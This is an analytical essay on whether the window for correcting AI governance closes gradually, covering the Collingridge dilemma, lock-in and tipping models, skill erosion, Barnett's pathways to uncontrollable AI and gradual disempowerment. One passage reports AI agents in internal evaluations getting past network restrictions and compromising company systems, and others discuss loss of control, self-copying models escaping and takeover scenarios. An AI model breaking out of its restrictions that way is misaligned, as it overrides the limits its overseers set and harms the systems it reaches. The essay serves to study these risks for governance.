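# Does the Window for Correcting AI Governance Close Gradually, and Can We Tell When a Threshold Has Been Crossed?

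## What does it mean for the window to close?

AI governance consists of the laws, company rules, technical standards and public institutions through which people decide how to build and use AI. Some of those decisions will prove wrong, and the question is whether societies will still be able to change them by then, and whether anyone could notice in time that this ability was declining. Policy documents usually discuss this in terms of a window. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote at the governor's request, draws a lesson from the early internet and warns that the chance to set up effective AI frameworks "may not remain open indefinitely".

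This worry is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave it its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy 1996) reconstructs his argument as saying that a society can avoid a technology's harms only if it knows that the technology has or will have harmful effects and can still change it. In the early years, change is easy but the society doesn't know about the harms. By the time it does, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to alter how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in the petrol. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but so many other things had come to depend on the car that changing it meant changing them too.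 Collingridge called this the dilemma of control, though most writers now call it the Collingridge dilemma.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that looks back over forty years of environmental and safety regulation, says experience clearly refutes the extreme version of the dilemma, in which controlling any technology is hopeless. Rich countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cut their emissions later. They could do so largely because a new technology often does its damage through old, well-understood mechanisms. A novel engine, for example, still emits known pollutants. But the article counts catching up late as success only if nothing collapses or changes for good in the meantime. It also lists kinds of risk that regulators have handled badly, including risks that depend on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, and risks from diffuse,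 loosely defined capabilities. AI fits both descriptions rather well, so the success with car pollution is less reassuring about AI than it looks.

Croy makes a different objection, that knowledge comes by degrees. People who considered the electric car in 1990 could not foresee everything, but they could foresee far more than anyone could about the petrol car in 1908. There is therefore a period in which people know something about a technology's effects and can still act on it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies the dilemma to AI, points out that Collingridge himself did not think it insurmountable. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, including his criteria for choosing technologies that stay easy to correct.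 For AI, the dilemma has mostly become a question about timing. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on global AI governance, describes early action as easy but uncertain, and says that delay makes the risks clearer but harder to deal with.

### Which correction, by whom, by when, at what cost?

Correction here means changing a rule, an institution or a use of AI after people find it to be wrong, in a way that also changes outcomes, so a new rule that everybody ignores does not count. The window for correction is the period in which named actors could still make a given correction in time and without unbearable expense or harm.

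That definition leaves some terms unspecified, and most discussions of "the window" do too. Suppose a welfare agency lets an AI system decide housing benefit claims, and after five years auditors find that it has wrongly refused thousands of people. The head of the agency can switch the system off that afternoon. Handing the decisions back to caseworkers might take two years, because most of them have left and nobody trained replacements. Repaying the people who were wrongly refused requires a record of each decision, and if the agency kept none, money won't solve the problem. A law against such systems needs a parliamentary majority, despite objections from the contractors and from a finance ministry that has already spent the savings. Without those records, the window for repayment has closed, possibly years before the audit, even though the agency can still switch the system off.

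The California report leaves some of these blanks unfilled. It names an object (frameworks for governing AI) and, loosely, an actor (the state), but gives no date and no ceiling on cost. It does say that the costs of inaction would be extremely high if the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, but acknowledges that this is uncertain. That position is reasonable for a policy report, but without a date or a cost ceiling, nobody could check in 2030 whether the window had closed.

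Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, and measures how revocable an action is by the cost of revoking it, which changes over time. If returning to caseworkers would cost the agency 1 million today and the cost doubles every year, an agency that can spend 10 million has about three years and four months to do it. If a scandal persuades ministers to spend 20 million, the agency has exactly one more year. The cost rises smoothly throughout, but the date on which the window closes depends as much on what people are willing to pay as on changes in the technology, so two observers who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether it is too late.

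### Revoking a decision and reversing its effects

*Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (Bergen, 2017) defines a technology as reversible if a society can both stop its further development and deployment and undo its undesirable outcomes. A government can revoke its decision to use nuclear power by closing its reactors, but most of the effects remain, including waste that stays dangerous for somewhere between 5,000 and 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle.

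Revoking a policy still helps, since closed reactors produce no new waste. But anyone who claims that an AI policy is reversible should state whether they mean that it can be revoked or that its effects can be undone. In the welfare case, switching off the system protects the next applicant but doesn't help a family that lost its flat two years ago. People can also disagree about what counts as "undone". For Verbruggen, it depends on whether people insist on getting the identical thing back or will accept something that does the same job. The agency may see another flat of the same size as restoration when the family does not.

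### Three things called the threshold

A threshold is a value of some changing quantity beyond which a system behaves differently or a stated judgement applies. In arguments about AI, the word has at least three meanings.

One kind of threshold is a capability threshold, a level of AI ability, written down in advance, that is meant to trigger safeguards or a halt. For instance, a developer might commit to tighter security once a model can carry out a certain class of cyberattack. A model crosses the threshold when it gains that ability, whether or not anyone has lost control of it.

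Technical control is lost when nobody can in practice monitor, constrain or stop a system. This may not happen at a single point. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how analysts could use public information to detect loss of control, treats it as "a matter of degree, not a threshold event". For example, an operator might be able to stop a system but not see what it is doing, or might stop most copies and miss a few.

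The window can also close when institutions lose the ability to correct AI, so that the off switch works but nobody is in a position to use it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical from institutional control most clearly. It says institutional control exists when identifiable people have what they need to decide that someone should use the technical controls. Institutional control depends on technical control but cannot guarantee it, and technical control protects very little without institutional control.

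Confusing a capability threshold with the closing of the window leads to bad inferences in both directions. A company that shows its model is below a capability threshold has not shown whether a legislature could still change course. A model well above the threshold may sit in a laboratory where several people are able and willing to shut it down.

### The point of no return

The ability to correct can be lost long before anything that looks like a catastrophe. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, defines the date that matters as the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might fall years before any AI holds political power. He was writing for people planning careers in AI safety, who tended to count backwards from when AI might take over. He credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the same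 idea, that people should plan around the time when action is possible rather than the time of the event.

His three scenarios show how much the thresholds can differ. In the first, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rivals are about to build their own, and too little time remains to persuade them not to. The outcome is settled even though the developer still has technical control of its own system. In the second, many narrow AI systems have spread through the economy, and their capabilities are improving much faster than safety techniques. The systems earn so much money that opposition to slowing down is too strong to overcome. In the third, AI systems are good at little besides persuasion, but persuasion tools have so damaged public reasoning that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

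These are sketches, with no estimate of how likely each one is. They show that the sequence is possible, so "no AI has taken over yet" is a poor argument that time remains.

A commenter on *The date of AI Takeover* used a falling ball to show a weakness in the definition. A one-kilogram ball gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second it falls, and the last moment to stop it from hitting the ground depends on the strength of the net. If the net can hold a ball with momentum (mass times speed) up to X, that moment comes X/9.8 seconds after release, which is five seconds for a net that holds 49 kilogram-metres per second and ten for a net twice as strong. A point of no return likewise depends on both the process and the means available for intervening in it. Kokotajlo agreed, and pointed out that his definition already refers to a "we" whose influence is at stake.

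His "we" is narrow, however. Safety researchers could lose influence while courts, legislatures or a new mass movement gained some. For governance, it is more useful to define the point of no return more strictly, as the threshold beyond which a given correction is no longer feasible for anyone able to attempt it.

Kokotajlo also allowed that the loss might be gradual, spread over several years, and that it might have begun years ago. This is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same discussion that he meant the loss to be relative to whatever influence people have now, which puts the point of no return in the future by definition. If influence halves every year, and "too late" means having lost three quarters of the present amount, then the point is always two years away, even as influence dwindles to almost nothing. A moving baseline makes sense for someone deciding what to do next,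 because past influence is gone, but telling whether a society is losing influence requires comparison with a fixed date.

### Unable to switch it off, or unwilling

Gabriel Alfour, who writes on the politics of AI, distinguishes a hard point of no return from a soft one. At the hard point, AI systems can prevent people from turning them off. At the soft point, people could still turn them off but no longer want to, because the systems have become part of the economy, the armed forces, the rivalry between states or people's romantic lives. He thinks the soft point is likely to come first and be about as hard to reverse.

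There is already a mild example of this mechanism. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5. It was technically able to keep the older model off, but brought it back for paying customers because so many users liked it.

Unwillingness alone proves little, though. People who keep a system running because it serves them well have not lost anything. The soft point becomes a problem when they come to see the system as harmful and still can't bring themselves, or their governments, to act. Alfour also describes the soft point as a shortage of geopolitical will, which invites a sharper objection. One reader replied that this will is absent now but might appear after a shock, and might then vanish again. Something that comes and goes cannot mark a point of no return. Alfour answered that he had expressed himself badly and meant a state of affairs so captive that no independent will to govern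 is left.

The answer preserves the concept but makes it much harder to apply. A failed bill or a summit without results is evidence only about political will this year. To show that the soft point has passed, someone would have to show that the possible sources of new will (parties, courts, a press, officials whose budgets and careers don't depend on AI companies) are no longer independent, which no one can tell from a vote.

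### What institutional control consists of

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest looking for such a loss by checking separately each of the four things they say institutional control requires: information, authority, independence and time. An organisation can lack any one of them while the others appear intact.

Events at OpenAI in mid-2026 illustrate the need for information. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of its own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July, so for two months the people who could have intervened had no adequate reason to do so.

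Authority means the power to stop something, not just the right to warn about it. Outside evaluators at the leading AI companies can look, ask questions and publish. As of October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues had found no company that described who outside the company could stop anything. Formal power isn't enough on its own. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and used many of them over several years, but it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

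Whether checkers are independent depends on who pays them and who can dismiss them. The paper's example is the Boeing 737 MAX, where the American regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft and two crashes killed 346 people.

Even a well-informed, independent official with full authority has no control over a decision that has already taken effect. If nobody can reverse the decision, control has to come beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that AI companies publish how long each new generation of system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They treat a widening gap between the two times as a warning sign. They don't think control is lost on the day checking starts to take longer than building, because they see no reason why the two times should be equal or why equality should mark anything. They would instead watch "review debt", meaning whether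 a company starts the next system before anyone has dealt with the serious open questions about the last one.

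## Can a gradual process contain a sharp point of no return?

A gradual process can contain a sharp point of no return. A steadily growing push may produce a steady response, or almost none for years and then a collapse, and we can't tell which will happen from the push alone. A window can close in at least four ways. Reversal can become gradually harder, with no threshold. Chance events can move a process into a state it never leaves. A system can withstand a growing push for a long time and then tip into another state. Or a single event can destroy something that the correction needed.

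The welfare agency where the cost of returning to caseworkers doubles every year is an example of the smooth shape. Each month's delay adds about 6 per cent to the bill, whether it comes early or late. An observer inside the agency won't find a threshold in its systems, however carefully she measures, because the budget determines the closing date.

Now suppose a contractor wipes the only record of past decisions while moving the agency to a new server. From that day, the agency can no longer repay the families it wrongly refused. The observer may not notice, since nobody opens the old files until somebody asks for them.

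A single event of this kind can still look gradual when described by its probability over time. If the chance of losing the records is 5 per cent a year, the chance that they survive is about 77 per cent after five years and 60 per cent after ten. At any given moment, though, the agency either has the records it needs to repay people or has lost them. Some talk of a "gradually closing" window probably refers to this falling probability, in which case it would be a mistake to look for gradual decline inside the agency.

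### A race that ends at a lead of 20

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how chance can carry a market to a barrier. The journal version is *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In Arthur's model, two new technologies compete to replace an old one, and each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Railway track gauges are a real example. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains that a gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the connecting railways use it. Adopters in the model come in two types, each naturally preferring a different technology. They arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it.

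Arthur left the model in symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose welfare agencies are choosing between two AI systems, a fast one and one that keeps a full record of every decision. Half the agencies prefer the fast system by 10 units of value, and half prefer the recording system by 10. The system that more agencies have adopted gains 0.5 units of value for each agency it is ahead by.

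While the lead is small, every agency follows its own preference, and the lead moves up or down by one like a running count of heads minus tails. When the fast system is 20 agencies ahead, its lead is worth 20 × 0.5 = 10, which cancels the preference of agencies that favor the recording system. If agencies that value the two systems equally choose the leading one, both types now choose the fast system, the lead grows with every arrival, and the recording system never gets another customer. The same happens in reverse if the recording system gets 20 ahead. Mathematicians call such limits absorbing barriers.

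The odds come from the gambler's ruin, a standard formula that *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* applies to this case. If either system wins once it leads by 20, a system that leads by 15 wins with probability (15 + 20)/40, or 35/40. A minister who sees that lead and concludes that the leading system will win will be wrong one time in eight. On average, another 175 agencies will choose before the race is over.

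Suppose the government later learns that agencies without records can't correct their mistakes, and wants new agencies to choose the recording system. At a lead of 60, the fast system's popularity is worth 30, so an agency that prefers records by 10 needs a subsidy of 20 to choose the recording system. Paying only the agencies that prefer records stops the lead from growing, on average, but doesn't shrink it, because the agencies that prefer speed still choose the fast system. To get back to a tie, the government must also pay the agencies that prefer speed, starting at 40 each.

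The last column below gives the average total cost of returning to a tie if the government pays each arriving agency just enough to choose the recording system.

| Lead of the fast system | Chance that the recording system wins unaided | Subsidy each dissenting agency needs | Average cost of returning to a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 25% | 0 | 64 |
| 15 | 12.5% | 0 | 105 |
| 19 | 2.5% | 0 | 143 |
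| 20 | 0 | just over 0 | 153 |
| 21 | 0 | 0.5 | 163 |
| 40 | 0 | 10 | 458 |
| 60 | 0 | 20 | 963 |

Lock-in has an exact threshold here, because the recording system could still recover by luck at a lead of 19 but not at 20. The cost of undoing the lead, however, doesn't jump at 20. The point of no return is a lead of 20 if agencies are left to themselves, but 43 if a government can spend 500, and nothing special happens in the market when the lead reaches 43. The chance of an unaided recovery doesn't drop suddenly at 20 either, since most of it is gone well before then.

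An observer who doesn't know how much each agency values the systems sees mixed choices, then an unbroken run of one system. Short runs also happen by chance, so she has to wait before concluding that the barrier has been crossed. Ten agencies in a row would choose the fast system by chance only once in 1,024 times, which is fairly convincing evidence. But if the run began at the barrier, the lead has reached 30 by then, and each dissenter needs a subsidy of 5.

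Arthur concluded that the timing of intervention matters a great deal in such markets and very little in ordinary ones. A government that knows what outcome it wants does best to influence the competition at the start. After lock-in, a small subsidy achieves nothing, and a large one may drive out the leading technology, even if the government wanted both to survive.

The barrier's sharpness also depends on the simplifying assumption that every agency's preference is worth exactly 10. If preferences ranged from 5 to 15, the first dissenters would give up at a lead of 10 and the last at 30. Arthur expected varied adopters to make the barrier gradual in this way. He also noted that if the benefits of popularity level off, both technologies can share the market. So increasing returns don't guarantee lock-in, and when lock-in does happen, it may not have a precise date.

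### How often do bad choices lock in?

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis are the main critics of this theory. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they accept that early choices have lasting effects but doubt that these effects often do avoidable harm. A lasting choice may be perfectly good, or it may turn out badly although nobody could have known better at the time. It is an avoidable market error only if people knew of a better option, could feasibly have taken it and still did not.

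Liebowitz and Margolis think this last case needs unusual conditions. Somebody must know that the other technology is better but be unable to profit from that knowledge. Normally that person could buy the rights to it cheaply, subsidise the first users and recover the money from later ones. The two economists are criticising a simpler example of Arthur's, in which all adopters are alike. The first adopter gets 10 from one technology and 4 from the other, but the second becomes better once more than thirty people use it. They argue that adopters who can see those numbers and expect a large market can all choose the second technology from the start.

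Home video is their main historical case. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format in the summer of 1977. VHS cassettes were larger and held more tape, so the new machines could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax. In the terms of the agency example, longer recording time was worth more to buyers than Sony's lead. People had often cited this case as an example of the market choosing the inferior product, but it seems to show nearly the opposite. One case can't establish how common lock-in is.

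Arthur ruled out this kind of rescue by assuming that the technologies in his model are open to everyone and that nobody sets their price. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often those assumptions hold in the real world.

The critics have a good point about products with owners, but it is weaker for rules and institutions. Nobody owns the requirement that an AI system keep records, and nobody can recover the cost of promoting it from the families who would benefit twenty years later. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their negative finding to private markets and say that less is known about other settings. A window can also close without anyone making an avoidable mistake, as in Collingridge's dilemma. Liebowitz and Margolis don't call that inefficient, given what people knew at the time, but the correction is still hard to make.

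### Tipping and hysteresis

In Arthur's model chance decides which way the market goes. A tipping point can arise without any chance at all, from a push that grows a little at a time. The simplest equation that behaves this way is

dx/dt = h + x − x³

Here x stands for the welfare agency's ability to handle claims without AI, on a scale where +1 is healthy and −1 is full dependence, and dx/dt is the rate at which that ability changes. The outside push, h, rises with training budgets and falls with cheaper AI or staff cuts. The middle term, x, is a feedback. Ability supports itself because experienced caseworkers train new ones, and dependence also supports itself. The −x³ term stops either from growing without limit. The numbers come only from the equation, since no one has measured an agency this way.

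The system comes to rest where h + x − x³ = 0. With no outside push (h = 0), the resting points are x = −1, 0 and +1. The one at 0 is unstable, like a ball balanced on a ridge, and the other two are stable. If h then falls slowly, an agency that starts in the healthy state, x = +1, comes to rest at about 0.88 when h = −0.2, 0.79 when h = −0.3 and 0.63 when h = −0.38. By then it has lost some ability, though not dramatically.

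The healthy state and the ridge meet where 3x² = 1, which gives x ≈ 0.577 and h ≈ −0.385. Below that value of h, neither exists. The only resting point left is the dependent state, near x = −1.16, and the agency falls towards it. Once the agency has arrived, raising h back to −0.38 doesn't help, because the dependent state exists there too. Even at h = 0, the agency stays at x = −1. It climbs back to the healthy state only when the dependent state disappears, at h ≈ +0.385. A fall of 0.385 from neutral was enough to push the agency out of the healthy state, but bringing it back takes a rise of 0.77. This is hysteresis, which means that undoing a change takes a larger shift in its cause than producing it did.

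For most of the way down, an observer would see a moderate decline that gets a little steeper, much as in an agency where the reversal needed grows smoothly with delay. The observer can't distinguish the two cases from the trend alone, although statisticians look for other early warnings, such as slower recovery from small shocks. The difference matters for policy because near h = −0.385 a small delay can double the size of the reversal that the agency will need, while in the smooth case the same delay increases it only slightly.

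### Crossing a threshold without being lost

The fall starts slowly. If h slips from −0.38 to −0.39 and stays there, x takes about 25 units of the model's time to reach zero, and it stays above 0.5 for roughly the first 18. At h = 0, the agency recovers from most of a small disturbance within one unit. So just past the threshold, the agency still looks moderately healthy for a long time, even though the healthy state no longer exists.

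During that period someone can still rescue the agency. If h rises back to −0.3, the ridge reappears at x = 0.34, and an agency still above that value recovers to 0.79, while one that has already fallen to 0.2 keeps falling. If h returns to 0, the ridge moves to 0, and the agency at 0.2 also recovers. The point of no return therefore lies beyond the threshold, and a stronger rescue moves it further out.

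Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting Tipping Point Thresholds in a Changing Climate*, studied this delay in simple climate models. One represents the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents driven by differences in temperature and salt. They set its threshold at 4°C of global warming and compared two paths that both end at 1.5°C. In one, warming peaks 1°C above the threshold and takes about 3,500 years to settle. The flow collapses from 9 to 2 sverdrups (a sverdrup is a million cubic metres of water a second) and doesn't recover. In the other, warming peaks 2°C above the threshold but settles in 1,150 years. The circulation weakens a great deal but recovers, because the overshoot is shorter.

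They also give a rule for overshoots with a simple symmetrical shape. The system survives if the height of the overshoot, divided by the distance between the threshold and the final level, is less than 16 × (τ/t)², where τ is the time the system needs to recover from a small disturbance and t is the time it spends over the threshold. Doubling the time over the threshold therefore cuts the maximum safe height to a quarter. For a system with a threshold of 4°C, a final level of 1.5°C and a recovery time of 100 years, an overshoot of 1°C is safe for about 630 years and one of 2°C for about 450 years.

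Fast systems can safely overshoot a threshold for much less time. In the models of Amazon forest loss and monsoon disruption, Ritchie and colleagues found that an overshoot was safe only for decades or even years. They chose the thresholds in advance from earlier estimates, and their analysis leaves out random variation and the chance that one tipping system sets off another. In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), co-author Peter Cox took the result to mean that there is always value in trying to slow and reverse climate change, while another researcher, Lade, feared that people would misread it as permission to wait a century.

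In AI governance too, a society may still be able to correct course after crossing a threshold, and it may have crossed one even though nothing has collapsed. But the grace period helps only if somebody reverses the push. Warming comes back down in both ocean scenarios, but too slowly in one of them. If the agency stops adding AI systems but keeps the ones it has, h stays at −0.39 and the fall continues. To stop it, the agency would have to rebuild its staff or take work back from the AI before its remaining ability ran out.

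### A tipping model of human skill

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, March 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies similar mathematics to people's skills, using two equations. In the skill equation, people learn by doing tasks themselves, learn slowly when they have very little skill or are already close to mastery, and forget in proportion to how much they delegate. In the delegation equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and more still when others around them delegate. The name comes from ecology, where a richer food supply for prey can destabilise a whole population of predators and prey, and in this model better AI takes the place of the richer food supply.

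The equations have two stable states when AI capability, measured as a fraction of expert human performance, is below 1. People either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and have no skill left. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps at different levels of AI capability. When capability was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. Average skill ended at 0.594 when capability was 0.85 and at 0.162 when it was 0.90, so a 0.05 increase in capability cut the remaining skill by nearly three quarters. Final skill drops most steeply near a capability of 0.85, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold.

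That threshold is the steepest part of a simulated curve, and it moved between about 0.82 and 0.925 when Park and colleagues changed their assumptions about forgetting, learning, social pressure and the range of tasks that AI can do. In the equations themselves, full skill remains stable until AI capability reaches 1. The simulated collapse comes earlier because of random variation between people and their starting point. They begin with an average skill of 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is already better than most of them. When the researchers start the equations at a skill of 0.95 with hardly any delegation, skill stays near 1 for every AI capability below 1. A population's history may well matter in reality too, in which case no single number can serve as the threshold for every profession.

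The paper also gives inconsistent recovery times, which weakens the claim that the loss is irreversible. It gives 77.8 time units for people who start with almost no skill, but elsewhere about 2,000 units to get from zero to half of full skill. Solving the skill equation with the paper's values and no delegation gives about 92 units. If that is right, people who stopped delegating could relearn half of what they had lost in less than half the length of the simulation. The serious obstacle would be getting them to stop delegating, rather than an inability to relearn.

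The most impressive result is a fit to mathematics scores from PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds. With three parameters, the skill equation accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation in 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. But Park and colleagues measured delegation by each country's internet adoption, not its use of AI, and nearly all of the period came before pupils had chatbots. Curricula, migration and the pandemic may also have affected the scores, and they acknowledge that they can't establish cause. They also used internet adoption as an outside input to the skill equation, so the fit doesn't test the delegation equation or the threshold, which depends on both equations working together.

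The paper also places real AI systems on its scale by averaging their results on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 0.86, just past the threshold. With a lower, disputed estimate of its bar exam performance, it scores 0.83, just short of the threshold. The later models in the paper score between 0.94 and 0.96. However, the simulation's steps don't correspond to months or years, so the model gives no date by which a collapse in skill should have become visible. The absence of a collapse so far is therefore not evidence for or against the model.

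The mechanism is still plausible, and it doesn't depend on the exact threshold. Studies in which people lost their AI help find some decline in unaided performance. In the simulations, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised retained skill from 0.159 to 0.305 at a capability of 0.90. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as "a model-derived hypothesis" and say that testing it would require following people over time to see whether skill drops abruptly as AI improves, and whether it fails to return after the AI is gone.

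## What is closing the window on AI, and does it close by steps or by degrees?

Some changes that make AI harder to govern build up over years, and others would happen on a particular day. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen of them and asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they came to believe that developing it further posed unacceptable risks. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt to the development of the most advanced systems. He has a demanding correction in mind, an international limit on how powerful a model anyone may train.

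The limit would work by controlling chips. Training a leading model can take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised AI chips, but a few can run the finished model, so it is much easier to stop people from training a dangerous model than from using one. Under Barnett's regime, states would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computation. To enforce the ban, they would move all but small clusters of chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes training cheaper. They would also have to let rival states check all this. People could keep using today's models, because Barnett doesn't consider those catastrophically dangerous.

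He applies that label to models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, help build others that could, or be modified to do either. A model that automates AI research could count even if it were otherwise harmless.

No such regime exists. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept the inspections today, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites. The window in his title is the period when the regime would still work if leaders changed their minds.

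### Fifteen pathways

Barnett sorts his pathways into four groups and judges how easily governments could reverse each one, but he doesn't classify them as slopes or steps. In the last column, "slope" means a pathway that gets worse gradually, and "step" means one that happens at a definite moment.

| Group | Pathway | Barnett's rating | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | States can't track existing chips | Difficult | Slope |
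| Hardware | States can't track new chip production | Difficult | Slope |
| Hardware | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Reversible | Step |
| Training limits | Developers learn to train across many small clusters | Difficult | Slope |
| Training limits | Better algorithms make training cheaper | Almost impossible | Slope |
| Training limits | New methods need far less training | Almost impossible | Either |
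| Training limits | Restrictions on research fail | Difficult | Either |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | Step |
| Dangerous models | Such a model gets out | Almost impossible | Step |
| Dangerous models | A model that can survive and copy itself gets out | Almost impossible | Step |
| Politics | Society depends on AI and supports it | Difficult | Slope |
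| Politics | AI companies gain influence | Reversible | Slope |
| Politics | States refuse inspection | Reversible | Step |
| Politics | Nobody is willing to punish violations | Reversible | Either |
| Politics | War, or a world with more rival powers | Difficult | Either |

Gradual change can be as permanent as sudden change. No single day of algorithmic progress matters much, but the progress is almost impossible to reverse because researchers can't unlearn a cheaper way to train a model.

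The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and they cover only how permanent each change is, not how likely it is or how much it harms the regime. Barnett rates a state's refusal to admit inspectors as reversible, but the refusal could block the whole agreement while it lasts. Algorithmic progress is nearly irreversible, but governments can offset some of it by lowering the limit on training.

Many of these pathways matter much less for other corrections. Barnett notes that comprehensive monitoring of training may not apply directly to governance that relies on legal liability or on companies reporting their safety results. A court can award damages against an AI company without knowing where every chip in the world is. A disclosure law for the largest developers can work even if a rival state refuses inspections. For rules like these, training across small clusters, refusals of inspection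 and most of the hardware problems no longer apply. Company influence and dependence on AI still matter, because either can stop a parliament from passing or enforcing the law. The release of a dangerous model also matters, since an award of damages can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

### How steep are the slopes?

Chips are fairly easy to find for now. Measured by computing power, the vast majority are in relatively few large data centres, and most of those chips are in the United States. But Barnett points out that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly, through both legal sales and smuggling. For his regime, the absolute number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the world total, because enough of them for one large training run could defeat the ban. He gives no estimate of how many chips smugglers have moved. Smuggling worries him because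 the chips may leave no formal records, which would also make an estimate difficult.

New chips are easier to track because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature, so this part of the window is probably closing more slowly than the others on the list.

Algorithmic progress is much faster. Estimates of the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given level of ability range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, and the regime leaves clusters of up to ten chips unmonitored. If progress is steady and the chips and training time stay the same, someone could train the model on an unmonitored cluster after about six years and three months at the slow rate, or twenty months at the fast one. Lowering the limit to five chips would add less than eight months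 at the slow rate and about two at the fast one. The regime also restricts research to slow this progress, which Barnett thinks would be necessary if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Abilities also spread quickly once developed. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable chips can run it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that the abilities available to the public trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. *Data-centre slowdown* (2026), an opinion column in Mint, puts Chinese models behind American ones by a similar amount of time. Neither piece presents a measurement, and the lag could differ greatly from one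 ability to another.

Dependence on AI seems to be growing more slowly, if adoption is a guide. The Mint columnist finds that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly, and complains that his bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a failed transfer. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observes that American growth has been average, unemployment is below 5 per cent, and employment and wages are rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation.

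These are averages, and some sectors have moved much faster. Narayanan says in a September 2026 note that AI now writes basically all the code at many companies and teams. Adoption also differs from dependence. A welfare agency that could return to its caseworkers next month has adopted AI without depending on it, while one that has laid off its caseworkers may depend on a system that handles only a small part of its work.

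### From slopes to steps

The gradual changes matter partly because they make the steps more likely. In Barnett's table of how the pathways affect one another, eight of the fifteen, including algorithmic progress and all three hardware failures, can directly cause someone to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Only one pathway, training such a model, can directly cause its release.

As training gets cheaper and chips spread more widely, more groups could take this step. Suppose five groups could train a dangerous model, and each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so within four years is about 33 per cent. If the number of groups instead doubles each year, from five to forty, the chance rises to about 78 per cent. The percentages are invented, but the example shows how a smooth trend can lead to a sudden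 event even if no group becomes more reckless.

After that, governments have to watch clusters of a few chips instead of clusters of thousands. Deleting the model wouldn't restore the earlier situation, because the developer couldn't prove to other states that it had deleted every copy. Ordinary training already spreads copies over many chips and saves many intermediate versions. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. If rivals really are only months behind, one of them will train a similar model within months, even if the developer guards its own perfectly, unless the ban stops them.

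The step could also happen unnoticed. Barnett says nobody knows how much spread of hardware would be too much, what abilities a system will have once trained, or how to measure whether it is capable enough to set off dangerous further development. He therefore finds no clear points of no return on any of his pathways.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Barnett treats dependence on AI mainly as a political obstacle to his regime. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that it can be the catastrophe itself. In what they call gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, even if no AI disobeys its owner.

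The argument starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs workers who pay taxes and officials who carry out its orders, and a company needs staff and customers. This gives people influence even between elections. Caseworkers at a welfare agency who think a new rule is unlawful can refuse to apply it or talk to a newspaper, and ministers know that. Once an AI system decides the claims, ministers have less reason to care what the caseworkers think.

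People can start to lose influence well before AI fully replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, predicts that workers will first compete against teams of humans working with AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient, they will win business even when their work reflects human values less well, and such teams will run more of the economy.

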